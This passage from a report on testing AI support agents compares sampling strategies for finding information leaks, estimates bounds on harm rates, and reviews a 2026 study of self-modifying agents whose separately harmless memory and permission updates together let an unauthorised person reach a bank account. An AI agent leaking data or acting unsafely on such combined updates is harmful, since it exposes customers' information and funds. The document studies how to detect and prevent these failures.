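### Spreading tests or following use

Suppose a team can run 1,000 test conversations covering ten kinds of request. It can divide them in proportion to expected use or run 100 of each kind. The better choice depends on which kinds of request cause the agent to leak information.

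| Where the agent leaks | Chance of seeing a leak if tests follow use | Chance if each kind gets 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| In 4% of merge requests, which are 0.5% of use | 18% | 98% |
| In 0.1% of order-status questions, which are 60% of use | 45% | 10% |

Spreading tests evenly across kinds of request is much better at finding a fault in a rare kind and much worse at finding one in a common kind. Software researchers debated this for years as random versus partition testing, where partition testing means dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class. Duran and Ntafos found in 1984 that random testing was often nearly as good at finding faults as partition testing. Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, and that it works best when some class consists mostly of inputs that cause failures.

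If each class gets tests in exact proportion to its share of use, the chance of finding a failure is never lower than with purely random sampling, but the gain is often small. In the merge example, including exactly five merge requests among the 1,000 conversations raises the chance of seeing a leak only from 18.1% to 18.5%. To find faults in rare classes, the team has to test those classes far more often than customers use them.

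When testers choose tests to expose more failures, the results no longer show the overall harm rate directly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and compared seven ways of choosing which reviews people would check. With 200 reviews, simple random sampling exposed 16 to 23 errors on average, depending on the collection of reviews. A stratified method, which grouped reviews by how certain the model was and sampled from each group, exposed 70 to 79, but its estimates of the model's accuracy were often worse. A likely reason is that it left few tests for the large groups, so each error found there had a large effect on the estimate.

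Another method in the study, DeepEST, found 72 to 76 errors on two of the three collections and still estimated accuracy fairly reliably. A team therefore doesn't always have to choose between finding failures and measuring their rate. However, the model was wrong on about 1 review in 10, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods work for rare harms.

For the support agent, the owner can combine the two aims by weighting each class's upper bound by its share of use. Suppose the team runs 300 merge requests and 4,000 other conversations, all without a leak, and allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group. The upper bounds are 1.22% for merge requests and 0.092% for the rest. The bound on the overall rate is

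0.005 × 1.22% + 0.995 × 0.092% ≈ 0.098%

This is just under the threshold. It takes about 1,300 more conversations than the simplest test, but it is much better at finding faults in merge requests. If the agent leaks in 4% of merge requests, the 300 tested are almost certain to reveal the problem, whereas a random sample of 2,995 conversations would reveal it only 45% of the time.

### How modifications outgrow a test suite

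A new tool adds situations that the tests should cover. Suppose the refund tool adds a thirteenth feature, with the settings no refund, full refund, partial refund and store credit. The number of combinations rises fourfold, to about 67 million, and the number of pairs rises from 1,056 to 1,248. The old tests include only conversations without an automatic refund, so their coverage of pairs falls from 100% to 88%. All 144 missing pairs involve refunds, where new faults are most likely.

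The set grows even faster as tasks get longer. An agent that chooses among five actions at each step can follow 125 different sequences in three steps and nearly 10 million in ten.

An agent with stored memory can respond differently to the same request depending on earlier conversations. Tests that share a memory also depend on one another. Böhme suggests running every test from the same saved state. For an agent with memory, this would restore independence but hide any fault that depends on what the agent remembers. The owner could instead start each test with a memory drawn at random from those the agent has built up in real use.

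Modifications can also combine to cause harm. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills (stored procedures) and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another stores a bank account that the group may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

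For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They kept a pair only if the first three versions were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its task. They counted a failure when the agent with both updates did something unsafe and the record of the run showed that the behaviour depended on the combination. For sets of three updates, they also required every pair in the set to be safe.

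| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs among those kept | Unsafe sets of three among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

Nobody designed these updates to do harm, so the experiment is good evidence that separately approved changes can be unsafe together. The percentages are much less informative, because all the results come from one language model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo cases also use variants of a single banking request and the same new tool, so the 157 cases provide far less information than 157 independent ones would. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

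Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten possible memories, ten prompts and ten tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three of these groups. An eleventh memory adds 120 more. Testing every pair would not be enough, because three items can be unsafe together even when every pair of them is safe.

Testing the whole agent with all its updates installed helps, but only if the test conversations include the dangerous combinations of updates. Suppose 1 conversation in 50 involves a refund, 1 in 100 uses a stored note about a shared address, and the two are unrelated. Both occur in 1 conversation in 5,000, so a random test of 2,995 conversations has a 55% chance of never combining them. If every such conversation led to a disclosure, the agent would still be below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, and passing it would be correct. But it would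 make 200 disclosures a month through a fault that nobody had seen, and more if refunds or shared addresses became more common. After each update, the team should therefore write extra tests that combine the new part with the existing parts it is most likely to affect.

Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations while the agent runs. Their software keeps a list of combinations of parts that might interact, and checks an action only when every part of a listed combination has become active. With this check, the number of unsafe pairs fell from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench. The software checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions, which added about 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one unsafe pair across the three benchmarks but added 81 to 140 seconds per task. The faster method relies on a language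 model to decide which new combinations to add to the list, and it can't catch an interaction that the list leaves out.
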